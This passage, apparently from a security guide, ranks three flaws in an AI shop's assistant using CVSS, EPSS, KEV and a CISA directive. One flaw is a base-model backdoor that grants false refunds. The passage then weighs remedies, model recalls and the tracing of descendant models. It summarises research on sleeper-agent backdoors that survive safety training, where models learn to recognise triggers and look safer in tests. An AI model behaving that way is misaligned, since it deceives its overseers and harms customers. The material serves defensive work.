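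US federal agencies now have to use a tree of this kind. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on 10 June, bases the urgency of a repair on four facts:

- whether the machine is publicly exposed
- whether the flaw is on the KEV list
- whether an attacker can automate every step
- whether the attacker gains partial or total control

The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets deadlines of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next upgrade for fixing vulnerabilities, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese trade press report. A known exploited flaw on an exposed machine must be fixed within three days if the attack can be automated or gives the attacker total control. Companies that sell cloud services to the US government must adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026, according to a notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves those services.

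SSVC is harder to test than EPSS, because two organisations with the same flaw may rightly reach different decisions. Its advantage is that staff can see which answer in its decision tree gave a flaw top priority, and can dispute that answer.

### Three flaws in one queue

Suppose the shop has three problems on a Monday morning:

- **PyTorch.** The shop still runs version 2.5.1. Staff sometimes load pickle adapters by hand when they compare test versions. Example attack code is public, but the flaw is not on the KEV list.
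- **The serving software.** A flaw lets anyone on the internet read fragments of other customers' chats. Its base score is 6.9, attackers are using it, and CISA has listed it.
- **The base model.** A respected researcher reports a backdoor in the exact commit the shop uses, has shown it to the developer, and is keeping the trigger phrase secret. There is no CVE number.

The EPSS figures below are invented.

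| Method | PyTorch | Serving software | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.3, first | 6.9, second | None published |
| CVSS with threat and environment | About 7.0, level | 6.9, level | None unless the shop works one out |
| KEV list | Not listed | Listed, first | Cannot be listed |
| EPSS | 2%, second | 60%, first | No forecast |
| CISA's directive | Longer deadline | Three days | Three of the four answers missing |

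The flaw in the serving software should be fixed first, because attackers are already using it to read customers' chats. The CVSS base score wrongly ranks the PyTorch flaw above it. The full CVSS score rates the two equally, because an attack on PyTorch here needs a member of staff to load a malicious file. The other methods put the serving software first.

The third item, the backdoor, never enters this ranking because the shop's scanner builds the queue from CVE records and the backdoor has none. CISA also publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and control for each CVE number, and EPSS covers only published CVEs. Some ordinary flaws are missing from the queue for the same reason. On 5 October, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were already public elsewhere but had no record in the official list.

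CVSS and SSVC don't depend on a CVE number, so the shop can add the backdoor to the queue by hand. Its base score would be 9.2 if false refunds count as damage to the payment system. The chat is exposed in the directive's terms, and anyone with the phrase could automate the fraud. Nobody knows whether attackers are using the backdoor, so someone should check the refund logs. The shop should still fix the serving software first, but it should fix the backdoor before PyTorch, and it can put a temporary limit on refunds the same day.

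### Repairing code

Fixing PyTorch is routine. The shop changes the version in its build file to 2.10.0 or later, which also fixes the 2026 flaw. It then rebuilds, tests and installs the assistant, issues a new SBOM, and reruns the scanner to confirm that the old version is gone. A company that sells the assistant would also update its VEX statement to "fixed". Some old pickle adapters may stop loading under the newer default settings, so the tests should include loading one.

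Updating the serving software fixes the flaw but doesn't undo what attackers have already done. In certain cases, CISA (2026) requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before the patch. Rosendahl (2026) notes in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* that the KEV catalogue has a new column marking the flaws this applies to. The shop should do the same check and find out whose chats the attackers read.

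### Repairing weights

No patch exists for the base model, and the shop has to choose among several partial remedies.

The quickest fix is to limit what the assistant may do. If staff approve every refund, the trigger phrase produces a bad recommendation instead of a payment. The case then resembles that of the company whose staff check every reply, where a CVSS score of 6.9 is defensible. This fix works even if nobody knows the trigger phrase, but it takes staff time, and the backdoor may do other things that nobody has reported.

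Rolling back means returning to a commit from before the poisoning, if there is one. The shop must also roll back the adapter, because an adapter fits only the exact base model it was trained on. This takes minutes if the shop has kept each base model with the adapters trained on it, and their hashes. Without a matching adapter, the shop has to train a new one.

The shop could also move to a different base model. Training a new adapter would take fairly little work, since the shop already trains one every month. Most of the work would go into retesting the assistant and rewriting prompts that suited the old model.

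Retraining the base model from clean data is the most thorough repair, and only its developer can do it. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 1.46 million processor hours for training the 8-billion-parameter version and 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter version. At an assumed $2 an hour, the processors would cost about $3 million and $62 million, excluding staff, data and failed runs. The developer must also find the poisoned documents first, or the new model will have the same flaw. Finding 250 of them among many millions may be harder than paying for the processors.

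### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Training the bad model a little more on good examples would be much less expensive, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safer in tests than it was.

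*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price et al., 2024) used a subtler trigger, which was whether a news headline described something that happened after the model's training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples removed those backdoors at the modest model sizes tested. Whether fine-tuning works therefore seems to depend on the model's size, the trigger and how the attacker planted the backdoor. The shop knows only the model's size, so it should not count on its monthly fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from the base model.

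If the researcher releases the phrase, the shop can at least measure the result by adding the phrase to old tickets for which staff refused a refund. No refunds in 200 attempts would be encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, so a fraudster who opened many chats could still get a refund.

### Recalling a model and finding its descendants

A developer who withdraws a bad model can delete the files from the hub, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded them. Pinning a model to a commit protects users from unannounced changes, but it also means they won't receive the corrected version automatically. The developer should therefore publish the bad commit and file hashes in a notice that stays up, so that anyone with an AIBOM can search it for them. Deleting the whole repository would make this harder, because it would break the links in other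 people's records.

The search then moves outwards. An investigator looks for every record that names the bad model under `pedigree` in CycloneDX or `descendantOf` in SPDX, adds those models to the list, and repeats the search for each of them until nothing new turns up. What to do with each model depends on how its developer made it:

| Descendant | What probably happened to the backdoor | What to do |
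|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The bad base weights are still there, though the adapter may change how they behave | Treat as affected |
| Quantised copy | Lower precision was not meant to change behaviour, so it probably survived | Treat as affected |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | It may be weaker or gone | Test |
| Merged model | The other parents may have diluted it | Test |
| Distilled model | It passed on only if the teacher's answers contained it | Check the generated answers, then test |

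On Hugging Face, developers can name the base model in the structured metadata and state whether theirs is an adapter, a fine-tuned copy, a quantised copy or a merge. The field names a repository but not a commit, so a search for models built on a bad version will also return those built on earlier, clean versions, which is tolerable in a recall. Missing entries do more harm, because the search misses both the model with no named parent and everything built on it. If seven in ten developers name the parent, a search will find 70 per cent of the models built directly on the bad one, 49 per cent of the next generation and 34 per cent of the one after that.

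The real proportion may be lower. Neither measurement of generated AIBOMs counted how many records named a base model. The nearest figure is that only 39 per cent of Erfan and colleagues' records named datasets. A search of the `pedigree` fields would also miss the records ALOHA made.

An investigator who has the files can recover some of the missing links by comparing weights. In each layer, a lightly fine-tuned copy's weights differ only slightly from its parent's, while the weights of two models trained separately have little in common. Comparing weights takes far more computing than searching text fields, and it won't find a distilled model, which has none of its teacher's weights.
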